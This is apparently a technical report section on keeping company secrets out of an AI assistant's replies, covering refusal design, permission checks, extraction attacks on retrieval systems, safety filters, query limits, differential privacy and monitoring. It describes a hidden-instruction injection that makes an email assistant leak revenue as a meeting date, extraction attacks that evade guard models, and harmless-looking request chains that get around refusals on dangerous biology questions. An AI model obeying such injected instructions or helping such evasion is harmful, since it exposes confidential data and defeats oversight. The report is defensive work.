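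A secret can also affect replies that contain no refusal. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and then asked them for a short story. A second model, usually a copy of the writer, read two stories written with different secrets and had to decide which one was written with a given secret, so random guessing would be right half the time.

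None of the stories contained the secret word, but their subject matter often revealed it. When the word was "lighthouse", one model wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. In another version of the test, the writer also had to avoid every theme or image associated with the word. The table shows how often the guesser picked the right story.

| Model writing the story | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid everything associated with it |
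|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

A secret can leak even when the figure in the last column is low. With GPT-5.4, the guesser picked the wrong story 91.2% of the time, so anyone who reversed its choices would have been right just as often. The model had avoided the secret word so strongly that its story resembled the word less than an unrelated story did. When the secret word was "patience", for instance, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who throws a plate at a wall and drives off at high speed.

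To exploit this, an attacker has to know that the model is avoiding something. When Holtzman and West told the guesser to look for subjects that the writer seemed to be avoiding, it did better than chance only on the stories by Opus (59.5%) and Grok (69.8%). The stronger instruction protected the exact word much better than it protected the general subject. When the guesser had up to 20 attempts to name the word with no options to choose from, it succeeded with 45 of 210 stories under the ordinary instruction and 2 of 210 under the stronger one.

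When Holtzman and West asked for short jokes, the guesser did no better than chance, because some of the models kept telling the same stock jokes. Opus told the same joke for 11 of the 15 secret words. This result supports using fixed text for refusals, since a secret cannot affect text that never changes.

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues found a similar effect with numbers. They told eight commercial models to protect a secret number, then gave them harmless, unrelated tasks. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number. The team then trained a separate program to guess it from the models' outputs on the harmless tasks. In its best configuration against Claude Opus 4.6, the program guessed a four-digit number exactly 82% of the time, compared with 0.01% by chance. Against two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and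 Grok 4.1 Fast, it never did better than chance on numbers of four or more digits.

Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leak to what they call suppression, a model's systematic avoidance of the value it must protect. Suppose the company's assistant has to conceal that 40 people will lose their jobs. If the examples it makes up for other purposes often involve 20, 30, 50 or 60 people but never 40, an observer could guess the secret from the gap. Across the eight models, those that avoided the value more strongly also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Eight models are a small sample, and the correlation does not prove that avoidance causes the leak.

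The program guessed 5.4% of Opus's digits correctly when the secrecy instruction was one line long, no better than the 10% expected by chance, but 64.3% when the instruction was a long and detailed confidentiality policy. An operator who responds to a leak by adding more text about the secret could make the leak worse.

The attack works only if the attacker knows which model the product uses and how many digits the secret has, and if the instruction singles out a particular value to protect. But the attacker can train the guessing program on the public version of the model with made-up secrets, so none of that preparation would appear in the company's logs.

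The results for facts in prose were weaker. Fairoze and colleagues also tried to infer personal details, such as health conditions, from routine replies that Opus wrote with a user's stored memories in its input. At a false alarm rate of about 2.4%, their method detected 14.0% of the details that were present. A language model that read the replies and judged what they disclosed detected 8.2%. For most of the company's documents, this kind of leak is a smaller concern than an informative refusal, and the company can eliminate it by keeping secrets out of the model's input.

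### Comparing ways to decline

The company can control what its software shows when the assistant can't or won't answer. The simplest approach is to state the true reason each time, but the reason itself can reveal protected information. Inventive HQ's *How to Detect Database Inference and Aggregation Attacks* gives the example of a search for employees in a classified projects division. If the search returns "no results" for most names and "access denied" for one, the user learns that the person with that name works in the division. The table compares stating the true reason with three alternatives for a file that the user may not know about.

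| Design | Reply if the file exists | Reply if there is no such file | What the user can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reason | "Not permitted" | "Not found" | Whether the file exists |
| "Not found" for both | "Not found" | "Not found" | Nothing, but the reply may mislead |
| Fixed neutral reply | "I can't answer that from the documents open to you" | The same text | Nothing, including the reason |
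| Neither confirming nor denying | "I can neither confirm nor deny that" | The same text, if the company applies it consistently | Nothing if consistent; otherwise, whether the file exists |

A plain "not found" is convincing, and it is easy to produce if the software checks permissions before it searches. But a user may take it to mean that the company has no such document. Someone could then write a second redundancy policy because the assistant couldn't find the first, or assure a customer that no investigation is under way. The neutral reply avoids this by referring to the documents the user can open, so it is true whether the document is restricted or doesn't exist.

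A reply that neither confirms nor denies suits subjects that everybody knows are sensitive, but it works only if the company also uses it when it has no record. Suppose 6 of 300 employees have disciplinary files. If the assistant gives this reply only for those 6, the reply is as clear as a yes. If it gives the reply for all 300, an employee who gets it still knows only that the chance of a file is 2%. If it gives the reply for those 6 and for half of the other 294, the reply raises the chance of a file to 6 in 153, or about 4%, and any other reply proves that no file exists.

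A neutral text can fail in the same way. If the assistant normally answers questions about unknown companies with a friendly suggestion to rephrase, and shows the neutral text only for Northfield, the neutral text amounts to a refusal. The assistant has to choose its reply by a simulatable rule, whatever the reply says.

As with links to closed documents, the rest of the response has to match what an unsuccessful search returns. An employee can recognise a refusal if it arrives in half a second when an unsuccessful search normally takes three. Suggested follow-up questions can also reveal a refusal.

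The model shouldn't choose the wording of a refusal, even if it usually follows instructions. Suppose it always gives the neutral reply when a file doesn't exist, but replies "not permitted" 10% of the time when the file does exist. An employee who asks 29 times about an existing file would then have about a 95% chance of seeing the revealing reply at least once, if the runs are independent. Software that selects a stored reply avoids this problem unless it is programmed incorrectly.

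### Telling users why

Neutral replies hide permission mistakes from the people they affect. If a human resources manager's permissions are set incorrectly and they ask whether a candidate for promotion has ever had a warning, the assistant will reply that it can't answer from the documents available to them. The manager may take this for a clean record, or may spend an afternoon rephrasing the question. If the assistant had replied "Not permitted", the manager would have made a quick call to the IT department.

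The company can limit this harm by explaining its rules in advance without explaining individual decisions. It could publish a page for all staff stating that the assistant never discusses named employees' disciplinary records or possible mergers with anyone outside the responsible teams. Each neutral reply could link to that page and name a person who can check the user's permissions. If the link appears every time, it reveals nothing about the user's question.

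The help desk staff behind the link need to follow the same rule. If they tell one employee that there is nothing to find and another that the request needs the board's approval, their answers reveal whether a file exists, which the software was designed not to do. Before giving the true reason for a refusal, they should check that the caller is allowed to know the file exists.

An employee who asks about their own disciplinary file has a stronger claim to an answer than a curious colleague. The assistant could direct all such requests to human resources, whether or not the employee has a file. Human resources can confirm the person's identity and give a full answer, which the employee would not get from a neutral reply.

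The company should also record the real reason for each neutral reply so that it can find wrongful refusals, since users can rarely report them. That record shows which questions involved closed files, so it needs the same protection as the files.

Many refusals need no such caution, because the existence of the content isn't secret. The following choices would fit the company's written rules on acceptable disclosure:

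| Subject of the question | Who is asking | Suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| A named colleague's disciplinary file | Staff outside human resources | The same neutral text for every name, with a link to the published rule |
| The merger file or the plan to shut a site | Staff outside the board | The same neutral text for every company or site |
| The minutes of a board meeting that everyone knows took place | Staff outside the board | "Not permitted", with the name of someone to ask |
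| More quotations from the licensed market report | Someone who has reached the limit | The true reason, and when they can ask again |
| The text of the system prompt | Any user | A statement that it is confidential, with a description of its general purpose |

Giving the true reason in the last three rows does the company almost no harm. An employee who knows about the quotation limit can plan around it and won't mistake a licensing rule for a gap in the report.

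## Limiting what reaches the model and what appears in an answer

A model can't reveal a document that the product never uses in replying to that user. For content an employee may not see at all, such as the merger file, the company's software can look up which documents the employee may open before it searches, and let the retriever search only those.

### Permission checks before retrieval

The aim is that an employee's replies should be the same as if the closed documents did not exist. Let K be the whole knowledge base and K_u the documents that user u may open. For every question q and every possible reply r, it should be true that

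P(r | q, K) = P(r | q, K_u).

The formula compares probabilities because a model's wording varies from run to run. The reply r includes every signal, from citations to response times. If the equation holds, ten thousand replies reveal no more about the closed documents than one does, because none of them depends on those documents.

The equation can fail even when the product searches only the open documents. Many keyword search engines give more weight to words that are rare in the collection. If the engine also counts words in closed documents, a new closed file about Northfield makes that name less rare and can change the order of the open results. A product that stores answers to common questions might also give one employee an answer it wrote for a human resources manager. An assessor should therefore ask which parts of the product, including suggested questions and automatic summaries,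 draw on documents with mixed permissions.

Some operators search everything and instruct the model not to discuss certain documents with certain people. This can't guarantee the same result as withholding the documents, because the model still reads them and may not follow the instruction. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared an instruction with an enforced rule, using trade documents called certificates of origin. The identities of the exporter, the producer and the recipient were confidential. In one condition, the prompt included an instruction to protect these identities. In another, software removed them before the model received the document. The study tested nine model configurations, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

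With only the instruction, the identities reached the model in all 439 trials. They appeared in the final answer in 56 of the 219 trials with adversarial requests. A small open model, Qwen3 8B, produced 47 of those leaks. The other eight configurations leaked in 9 of 159 trials, and three of them never did. Even a low leak rate doesn't guarantee that the identities stay hidden, because a user can keep trying. When software removed the identities, none reached a model or an answer, and the models completed 219 of 220 ordinary tasks, as many as with the instruction alone.

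Lee and Lee's enforced rule also had a serious gap, because it removed values only from named fields and some documents repeated a confidential value elsewhere, such as in free text. In all seven such cases the team could score, the value reached the model's input. Permission checks have a similar weakness because they restrict access to documents, not to individual facts. If the minutes of an open meeting mention someone's salary, any employee can learn it from the assistant, even one who can't open the pay review.

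### Shared conversations and fine-tuned models

A model's reply may reach people other than the person who asked the question. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that a model should use only content that every participant may access. The paper comes from Microsoft, which has built part of the proposal into a product. It argues from how these systems work and does not measure how often they leak information.

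One of its examples is an email assistant that searches a manager's files to draft replies. An outsider sends the manager a message with a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue and use the number as a meeting date. The revenue is 7 million, so the assistant suggests meeting on 7 May. The manager sees nothing wrong and approves the draft. A filter that looks for financial figures would probably miss the leak too. The permission check prevents it because the outsider isn't allowed to open the revenue file, so the assistant can't use that file in the reply.

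Bhatt and colleagues allow an exception when a person reviews the draft and explicitly consents to the use of a closed document. The software should name the document when it asks for consent, because the manager in this example could not have recognised the secret from the draft. If the assistant sends messages without review, the software has to leave the document out.

This rule makes answers in group conversations less complete. If a human resources manager asks about pay in a chat with a team leader, the answer should be based only on files that both are allowed to open, even though the manager would get a fuller answer when asking alone.

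When a company fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further on its own documents, permissions need to be checked earlier. The model may reproduce or paraphrase those documents without searching for them, so there is no retrieval step at which to check permissions. Bhatt and colleagues would therefore let someone use a fine-tuned model only if that person is allowed to read every document in its training set. A model trained on the company's whole knowledge base would be open only to people entitled to read every pay review, disciplinary file and board paper. Everyone could use a model trained only on documents open to all staff, but it would not learn from any department's private files.

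An administrator who knows which group will use the model can select the documents that everyone in the group may read. If the group is not known, Bhatt and colleagues look for a set of people and documents in which every person may read every document, with as many person-document pairs as possible. Finding the largest such set is computationally hard, so their method starts from the company's existing access lists. For each list, it selects all the documents that everyone on the list may read, then adds anyone else who may read all of them. It then chooses the result with the most pairs.

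Access rights can change after training. An employee who leaves human resources must lose access to the department's model as well as its files. Access lists may also contain mistakes, which even a perfect check would enforce. Bhatt and colleagues mention both problems but leave solutions to later work.

Permission checks do not stop someone from copying what they are allowed to read. The equation would still hold if one employee extracted the whole market report, which all staff can read. To limit such copying, the company needs controls on the question, the search results or the reply.

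### Screening questions before the search

Qi and colleagues test four such controls in their benchmark. The first, query blocking, uses a language model to decide whether a question shows an intention to extract documents, and rejects it before searching if it does. This stopped most questions from the five attacks that explicitly ask for copies, but not IKEA's ordinary-looking questions.

Query blocking therefore catches people who ask openly for large amounts of text. One advantage over later filters is that its refusals reveal nothing about the documents, as long as the classifier's instructions contain no secrets.

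The benchmark does not report how many honest questions the classifier would block. An employee has good reason to ask for the exact wording of a notice clause, but a classifier could mistake that for extraction. Even a small error rate matters when hostile questions are rare. Suppose staff ask 2,000 questions a day, of which 10 are hostile, and the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would block about 20 honest questions a day and catch at most 10 hostile ones.

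### Setting a minimum similarity score

A similarity threshold discards retrieved passages that score below a set minimum. This hinders attacks that use strange text to reach unexplored parts of the collection, because such text tends to match every passage poorly. The table shows how the threshold affects retrieval effectiveness, averaged over four collections.

| Attack | No threshold | With threshold |
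|---|---|---|
| DGEA | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| Random embeddings | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| CopyBreak | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | 24.5% | 31.3% |
| Random tokens | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| Random text | 11.7% | 6.0% |

IKEA's score rose with the threshold in place, but this does not necessarily mean that it extracted more. The score is the number of distinct passages divided by the number supplied, and the threshold reduces the number supplied. Suppose an attacker asks 200 questions and the system supplies 4 passages for each. If 196 of the 800 passages are distinct, the score is 24.5%. If a threshold removes half of the 800 and 125 of the remaining 400 are distinct, the score rises to 31.3%, although the attacker has reached 71 fewer passages.

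The published percentages don't show whether this happened to IKEA. Assuming the number of questions stayed the same, IKEA reached fewer passages if the threshold removed more than about 22% of those supplied. In Qi and colleagues' separate tests on Chinese and Vietnamese medical collections, the threshold lowered IKEA's score from 15.8% to 13.7% and from 24.2% to 22.2%.

The same effect makes the threshold look less useful against the other attacks than it was. DGEA's score fell by 61%, but if the threshold also removed some of the passages supplied, the number of different passages reached per question fell by more. An assessor should compare how many different protected passages an attack reaches under the same query budget, rather than these percentages.

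A similarity threshold of 0.3 clearly weakened DGEA and the three random attacks but had less effect on IKEA and CopyBreak. On one medical collection, similarity scores clustered around 0.4 for IKEA and CopyBreak and around 0.2 for DGEA and random embeddings. Raising the threshold to 0.5 or 0.7 brought retrieval effectiveness close to zero for nearly all the attacks. It also greatly reduced recall, the share of relevant passages that the retriever finds, so honest users would get worse answers.

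The company can't just copy the 0.3 threshold, because similarity scores depend on the embedding model. It could collect a few hundred real staff questions and record the score of the passage that answers each one. A threshold that excludes 5% of those passages would hide the right passage for 1 question in 20. Short questions need particular attention, since an employee may type only "paternity" and expect an answer about parental leave.

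### Instructing the model to withhold or summarise

The other two defences in the benchmark are instructions to the model. One tells it not to reveal raw or private text from the retrieved documents. This generally reduced copying and the number of successful questions, but again not for IKEA. The instruction is easy to add, but the model can reveal something about the passages by refusing. The model may also withhold too much, because it can mistake a public office address for private information like a home address.

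The remaining defence tells the model to summarise the passages, including only what it needs to answer the question. If the question has little to do with the passages, the summary should be empty. Qi and colleagues give exact wording scores for this defence on the two medical collections:

| Collection | Attack | No defence | With summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Random tokens | 60.7% | 36.1% |
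| Chinese | DGEA | 53.4% | 20.8% |
| Chinese | IKEA | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Vietnamese | Random tokens | 100% | 4.2% |
| Vietnamese | DGEA | 99.0% | 12.9% |
| Vietnamese | IKEA | 2.0% | 0.1% |

The size of the effect varied a lot, and on the Chinese collection the random-token attack kept more than half of its original score. Retrieval effectiveness hardly changed, because the model still received the same passages. The wording scores are a weak measure of whether facts leak. A one-sentence summary of the plan to shut a site could still reveal which site will close, when, and how many people will lose their jobs.

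Summaries therefore suit the market report better than the closure plan, since the company lets staff have the report's facts but limits how much of its wording they get. Summaries can make ordinary answers worse when details matter. For example, a summary of the parental leave policy might leave out the condition that decides whether an employee qualifies.

### Filtering with a general safety model

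Some products use a separate safety model to check the prompt and the finished reply. Coşğun and colleagues tested their SNAPRAG attack against systems protected by Llama Guard 3, which sorts unsafe text into 14 categories such as violent crime, hate and privacy. Llama Guard checked the whole prompt, including the retrieved passages, and then any reply. Blocked questions still counted towards the attack's query budget, which was the same as in the tests without the filter.

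| Collection | Questions blocked | Recovered without the filter | Recovered with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 16.7% | 69.7% | 58.0% |
| Wikipedia | 40.8% | 68.5% | 50.7% |
| Neural Bridge | 10.8% | 79.3% | 75.3% |
| TREC-COVID | 6.7% | 92.1% | 91.8% |
| SciDocs | 1.2% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

The filter made the most difference on Wikipedia, but mainly by making the attacker ask more questions. SNAPRAG recovered 50.6% of that collection after 1,000 questions without the filter, and needed 2,000 to recover almost the same amount with it. The filter barely affected another attack, RAGThief, which recovered 55.9% of the Wikipedia collection with it and 56.2% without it.

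The filter seems to have reacted largely to the subject of the documents. It blocked 40.8% of questions on one collection and 1.2% on another, although every question carried the same command to copy text. On Wikipedia, it classified about half of the blocked questions as hate, probably because the passages discussed historical conflicts and protected groups. On BioASQ, a biomedical collection, it classified most blocked questions as specialised advice.

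The filter might therefore also block an honest question that retrieves the same passages. Coşğun and colleagues didn't measure how often that would happen. The blocks could also reveal what kind of document a question retrieved, because the filter reads the passages before deciding.

These results do not show that every filter would fail against SNAPRAG. Llama Guard's categories do not include extraction from a knowledge base, whereas the classifier in the benchmark by Qi and colleagues looks for the kind of command SNAPRAG uses. An operator who says a product "has input and output filtering" should explain what the filters look for.

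### Comparing replies with their sources

Before the user sees a reply, an overlap check compares it with the passages the model received to detect copying. If the two share a long run of words, or score too high on a measure such as ROUGE-L, the software blocks the reply or has the model rewrite it. The check doesn't need to judge the user's intentions, so it can catch copying in response to any question.

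Whether a limit on copying blocks a reply can depend on what the limit measures. If a 500-word reply contains a 50-word passage from the market report, a limit on the proportion copied might allow it, since only 10% of the reply is copied, but a limit of 25 consecutive copied words would not. Some passages need an exemption. For example, employees may have to read the exact wording of a safety rule, and the company loses nothing if the assistant quotes it.

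Checks for copied text can miss almost all knowledge extraction. Such a check would probably have allowed most of the replies that RAGCrawler collected, since they contained hardly any copied text. A filter on copied text also barely reduced the accuracy of the substitute system that Wang and colleagues built from IKEA's answers, compared with a filter on questions.

An overlap check, which looks for long runs of copied words, can't keep a salary confidential. The company could search replies for exact salary figures, but "about sixty thousand" might still get through. An overlap check is much better suited to enforcing a limit on wording, such as the one in the market report's licence.

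### Fixed snippets and permanent withholding

A limit on each reply does not cap the total a user can get, because the user can ask again. Google Books has a different kind of limit. Google copied tens of millions of books and let anyone search them for free, according to the US Second Circuit's appeal ruling in *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc* (2015). The authors sued, but the court held that Google's use was fair and did not infringe copyright, according to Weintraub Tobin's *When Copying is Not Copyright Infringement* (2015).

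Google Books users can search the full text of a book under copyright, but they usually see only snippets. Google divides each page into eight snippets, according to the trial ruling reproduced by the Berkman Klein Center (2013). A search shows at most three snippets from a book. Google also permanently withholds one snippet on every page and one page in every ten, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Another Page in the Google Books Saga* (2015) explains. Banner Witcoff's *Google Books Affirmed as Fair Use* adds that a search shows only one snippet per page, always the first match.

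A 300-page book has 2,400 snippets. Google withholds 30 whole pages, or 240 snippets, and one snippet on each of the other 270 pages. Searches therefore never show 510 snippets, or about 21% of the book. Seeing the remaining 1,890 would take at least 630 searches, at three snippets per search. In practice a user would need many more, because searches often return snippets the user has already seen, and some snippets may contain no word that brings them up.

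The limit of three snippets per search slows people down but does not cap the total they can collect. The trial ruling notes that a user could see many different snippets of the book *Ball Four* by making a series of slightly different searches. Only the permanently withheld text sets a firm limit, and up to 79% of the book can still be collected.

The appeal court also thought the snippets were unlikely to replace the book, citing the "cumbersome, disjointed, and incomplete nature of the aggregation of snippets" in a passage quoted by the U.S. Copyright Office. This reasoning may be less reassuring for an AI product, since a language model can put fragments in order and write sentences to connect them. The ruling also doesn't settle what the market report's licence allows, because a licence can be stricter than copyright law.

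Permanent withholding works against repeated questions because the software withholds the same text every time. If 20% of a report never appears in any reply, replies can't reveal more than 80% of it, however many questions a user asks. If the software instead withheld a different random 20% each time, someone who asked for every part twice would be missing only about 4% of the report, and after asking three times only 0.8%. The software must also withhold the same parts from every user, because two colleagues who each lacked a different random 20% could combine their copies and be missing only about 4%.

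Google can easily withhold part of a scanned page because it displays the page in pieces. A language model writes new sentences, and one sentence may combine several passages. If the model reads a withheld paragraph, its reply can paraphrase that paragraph even if software removes exact quotations. The software can't identify every sentence that depends on the withheld text, and some of those sentences may also draw on text the user is allowed to see.

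The company can restore the firm limit by keeping the withheld passages out of the model's input. Suppose it permanently withholds 20 of the market report's 100 passages. The search software could still use them to tell an employee which page to read, much as Google searches text it doesn't display. The assistant could never reveal anything found only in those 20 passages, unless the model had learned it in training. But it couldn't answer questions about them either, and the company wants staff to have the report's facts. Some of those facts might still come out through an executive summary that repeats them.

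According to Banner Witcoff, Google also shows no snippets for some kinds of book, such as dictionaries and cookbooks, because a snippet could replace the book. A reader may need only one definition or recipe. The market report may have similar parts, such as a table of forecasts that accounts for most of its price. The company would protect the publisher better by withholding that table than by withholding 20 passages at random.

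If the company wants to protect only the wording, it could let the model read the whole report and give the software a fixed list of sentences that replies may quote. The software would compare each reply with the full report, not just the retrieved passages, and have the model rewrite any long run of words copied from sentences outside the list. Staff would keep access to the facts, and no single reply could contain a long quotation from the protected sentences. A patient user could still collect shorter runs from many replies and join them.

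## Limiting what accumulates across queries and accounts

Short quotations and summaries limit what one reply reveals, but an employee can always ask another question. The simplest way to limit the total revealed is to limit the number of questions. If the company allows each account 50 questions a day, one account needs five days to ask 250, the fewest that could retrieve the whole knowledge base. Ten accounts could ask that many in one day using half their allowance. A real attack would take longer. If extracting half of the collection takes 500 to 1,200 questions, one account would need 10 to 24 days, and ten accounts would need 1 to 2.4 days.

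A daily limit delays an attacker but doesn't cap the total, since 50 questions a day adds up to 12,500 over 250 working days. It also does little to protect the plan to shut a site, which an employee could find with a handful of questions if the permission checks failed. But software can enforce the limit easily, and reaching it reveals nothing about the documents, because users can count their own questions.

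### Counting questions or counting passages

The company could instead limit how many different passages the assistant uses in its replies to one person. The software records which passages the model has received for each user and counts each passage once, however often it comes up. Suppose the company is choosing between a monthly limit of 300 questions and a monthly limit of 100 different passages:

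| Person | Questions in a month | Different passages | Over the question limit | Over the passage limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who looks up a policy now and then | 20 | 30 | No | No |
| Human resources adviser who asks about leave all day | 900 | 60 | Yes | No |
| New starter who reads about every department | 120 | 250 | No | Yes |
| Attacker whose questions retrieve passages at random | 250 | about 630 | No | Yes |

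The question limit stops the harmless adviser and misses the attacker. The passage limit stops the attacker but not the adviser, though it also stops the new starter. Auditors, lawyers and anyone else whose work covers many subjects would have the same problem. The company could let managers raise the limit for these people, and it could exclude from the count any documents that staff may freely copy, such as the parental leave policy.

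For the licensed market report, the company should count quoted words. Suppose each employee may receive at most 10% of the report's 20,000 words, which is 2,000 words, or 40 different quotations of 50 words each. The software records which sentences it has quoted to whom, and quoting a sentence to the same employee again doesn't count toward the limit. The company should keep this record for as long as the report is worth buying, since a yearly reset would let an employee collect another 2,000 words each year.

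Ten colleagues could still each collect a different tenth of the report and combine them, unless the company also limits quotations to the same fixed list of sentences for everyone.

The company also has to decide what happens when a user reaches the limit. If the assistant keeps answering from passages the user has already seen and refuses only when a question retrieves a new one, each refusal shows the user that there is more to find on that subject. To avoid this, the software can stop all searches for that user until the limit resets.

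### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much the system's replies can depend on any one document. The definition that Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Private-RAG*, apply to document collections compares two knowledge bases, K and K′, that differ by exactly one document. A system M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

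Pr[M(K) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(K′) ∈ O] + δ.

The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small extra allowance. A smaller ε means stronger protection. If δ is zero, the definition also limits how much an attacker's belief can change. Someone who starts out giving a document's existence probability p can end up with at most

p × e^ε / (1 − p + p × e^ε).

The table applies this to an employee who thinks there is a 50% chance that the merger file exists, and to another who thinks there is a 2% chance that a colleague has a disciplinary file.

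| ε | Largest ratio, e^ε | Highest belief, starting at 50% | Highest belief, starting at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 29% |
| 10 | 22,026 | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

At ε = 10, the guarantee permits near-certainty. An actual attack may achieve much less, but the mathematics doesn't rule it out.

### Adding up the privacy loss

Each reply uses up some of the protection. The simplest rule adds the values of ε, so 100 questions at ε = 0.1 give a total of 10. A result known as advanced composition gives a lower total for long series of questions, in return for a small δ. For k questions at ε each, the total is

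ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the two terms are 4.80 and 1.05, which add up to about 5.9. The total is lower because some replies make the document's presence look more likely and others make it look less likely, so the losses partly cancel.

| Questions at ε = 0.1 | Simple addition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 |

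Both totals are valid limits, so an operator can use the lower one. Even a total of 5.9 is high because, leaving δ aside, it would allow a 2% suspicion to rise to about 88%.

The total privacy loss has to cover all users together if they might share what they learn. If staff ask 2,000 questions a day at ε = 0.1 each, the total under simple addition reaches 10 after 100 questions, 24 minutes into an eight-hour day. Under advanced composition, reaching 10 would take longer, but still less than an hour and a half. Dinur and Nissim found the same difficulty with inexact counts.

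### Giving each document its own budget

MURAG, a method by Wu and colleagues, gives each document a privacy budget and deducts from it only when the document's relevance score for a question exceeds a fixed threshold. Once the budget runs out, the software leaves the document out of all later searches. If each deduction is ε_q and a document can serve M questions, the total is M × ε_q, regardless of how many questions people ask about other things.

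Wu and colleagues generate each answer by adapting a method that Koga and colleagues developed for single questions. The method divides the retrieved documents into separate groups, and the model uses each group to propose the next token. The system then chooses a token by a vote with random noise added. Each document belongs to only one group, so it can change only one vote.

A second version, MURAG-ADA, sets a new threshold for each question. It sorts the relevance scores into bands and counts the documents from the highest band down, adding noise to each count, until the running total reaches the number of documents it needs. This uses some of the budget but avoids deducting from it for documents that the answer won't use.

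The team tested both versions with three language models, OPT-1.3B, Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B. Two test sets contained 100 unrelated general-knowledge questions each, and a third, MQuAKE, contained 400 questions in linked series that often needed the same documents. For all three sets, the system drew its answers from a copy of Wikipedia with about 20 million documents. For a medical test, it answered 100 patients' questions from about 200,000 exchanges between patients and doctors.

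In the main experiments, each document could help answer only one question. With a total ε of 10, both versions usually answered the general-knowledge questions better than the same model without retrieval. Koga and colleagues' method, applied separately to each question with the privacy losses added up, needed a total ε above 1,000 for similar results.

This test of usefulness is easy to pass because the models were small and date from 2022 and 2023. A current model can answer many more general-knowledge questions without documents, so noisy retrieval would help it less. On the medical questions, MURAG did beat the model without retrieval at ε = 10, and that result is more relevant to an operator with private records.

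The fixed threshold worked poorly when questions overlapped. The next table shows what share of the documents retrieved for each question were truly among the 50 most relevant.

| Question set | Fixed threshold | New threshold for each question |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 78.8% | 92.6% |
| Trivia Questions | 72.2% | 94.6% |
| MQuAKE | 17.6% | 40.7% |

On MQuAKE, earlier questions had used up many of the documents that later ones needed. Letting each document serve five questions improved both retrieval and answers but multiplied the total ε by five for the same ε_q.

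The team also ran the 30-question membership attack by Naseh and colleagues on the medical collection. Its AUC fell from about 0.6 without protection to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The attack was already weak, so this is a modest test of the defence. The budget may also explain more of the fall than the noise does, because a document that can be used for only one question is unavailable for the attacker's other 29.

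The company's collection is too small for this method. If each question used 50 new passages and each passage could serve only one question, 20 questions would exhaust all 1,000 passages. The passage on parental leave might help one employee and then be unavailable to everyone else. Wu and colleagues suggest reusing earlier answers as source material, which causes no further privacy loss because those answers are already protected. That would help the next employee who asks about parental leave, if the first answer was correct.

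### Facts in many records and facts in one

Noise works well when many records support the same fact. Suppose an employer with 10,000 staff reports how many have had a disciplinary warning. At ε = 0.1, a standard method randomly shifts the count up or down by about 10 on average. If the true count is 400, the reported figure will probably be close enough for planning, but the same noise makes a count for a ten-person team useless.

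Pay totals need much more noise, because one person can change the total by a whole salary. If salaries can reach 200,000, the average error at ε = 0.1 is 2 million. That is 0.4% of a payroll of 500 million, but more than three times the 612,000 that the ten-person team earns.

If 40 of 50 medical records support a treatment, removing one of them hardly affects a vote. But only one document might state which site the company will close. Suppose the assistant would guess the right site one time in six without that document. When the document is present, it can name the right site at most 18% of the time with ε = 0.1 and at most 45% with ε = 1, so an honest board member could not rely on it.

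Exact wording is even harder to provide. If a system without access to the source has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a particular sentence, then even at ε = 10, access raises that chance to at most about one in 45,000. This protects the sentence well, but the same limit applies to a safety rule that staff need to read word for word.

Wu and colleagues also tried replacing the collection with artificial documents generated under differential privacy. In many settings, answers from these documents were worse than the model's unaided answers, even at ε = 200. They attribute this to the method, which is designed to match the general character of the collection and does not preserve particular facts.

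The guarantee also weakens when several documents contain the same secret. If five documents mention the closure and the limit for each is ε = 1, the combined limit is 5, which allows a ratio of up to 148. Differential privacy therefore suits a medical service that draws general lessons from many patients' records. Permission checks protect the company's secrets better, because these are mostly facts about the company and may appear in a single plan or in dozens of emails.

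### Monitoring requests together

Stateful monitoring evaluates each request together with earlier ones. In the company's case, a monitor might look for someone whose questions keep bringing up new passages much faster than those of colleagues in the same job. It might also look for a long series of questions that have the same structure or work through a single document from beginning to end.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested monitoring on a related problem, in which attackers seek help with a dangerous task through requests that each look harmless. The benchmark measures misuse uplift, which is the share of harmful tasks an attacker completes with a strong model's help minus the share a weaker, unguarded model completes alone. It also measures how easily a defender can detect the attempt.

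The main results on uplift come from 50 multiple-choice biology questions, selected because a weak model usually got them wrong and safety-trained models refused them. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered only 1.3% correctly because it refused most of them. An attacker who used a series of harmless-looking requests got 50.6% right, so refusing individual requests was not enough to prevent uplift.

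To test detection, Brown and colleagues simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests. For each user, the software kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests and passed them to a classifier, which judged them together. Judging requests together raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 for a fine-tuned version of Llama Guard 3, and from 0.71 to 0.86 for the larger Llama 3 70B.

With an AUC of 0.86, the classifier ranks the harmless user as more suspicious in about one in seven pairs of a harmless and a hostile user. Precision, the share of flagged users who are actually hostile, fell as harmful requests made up a smaller part of a user's history. The test assumes that the provider can link all of a person's requests, even across separate sessions.

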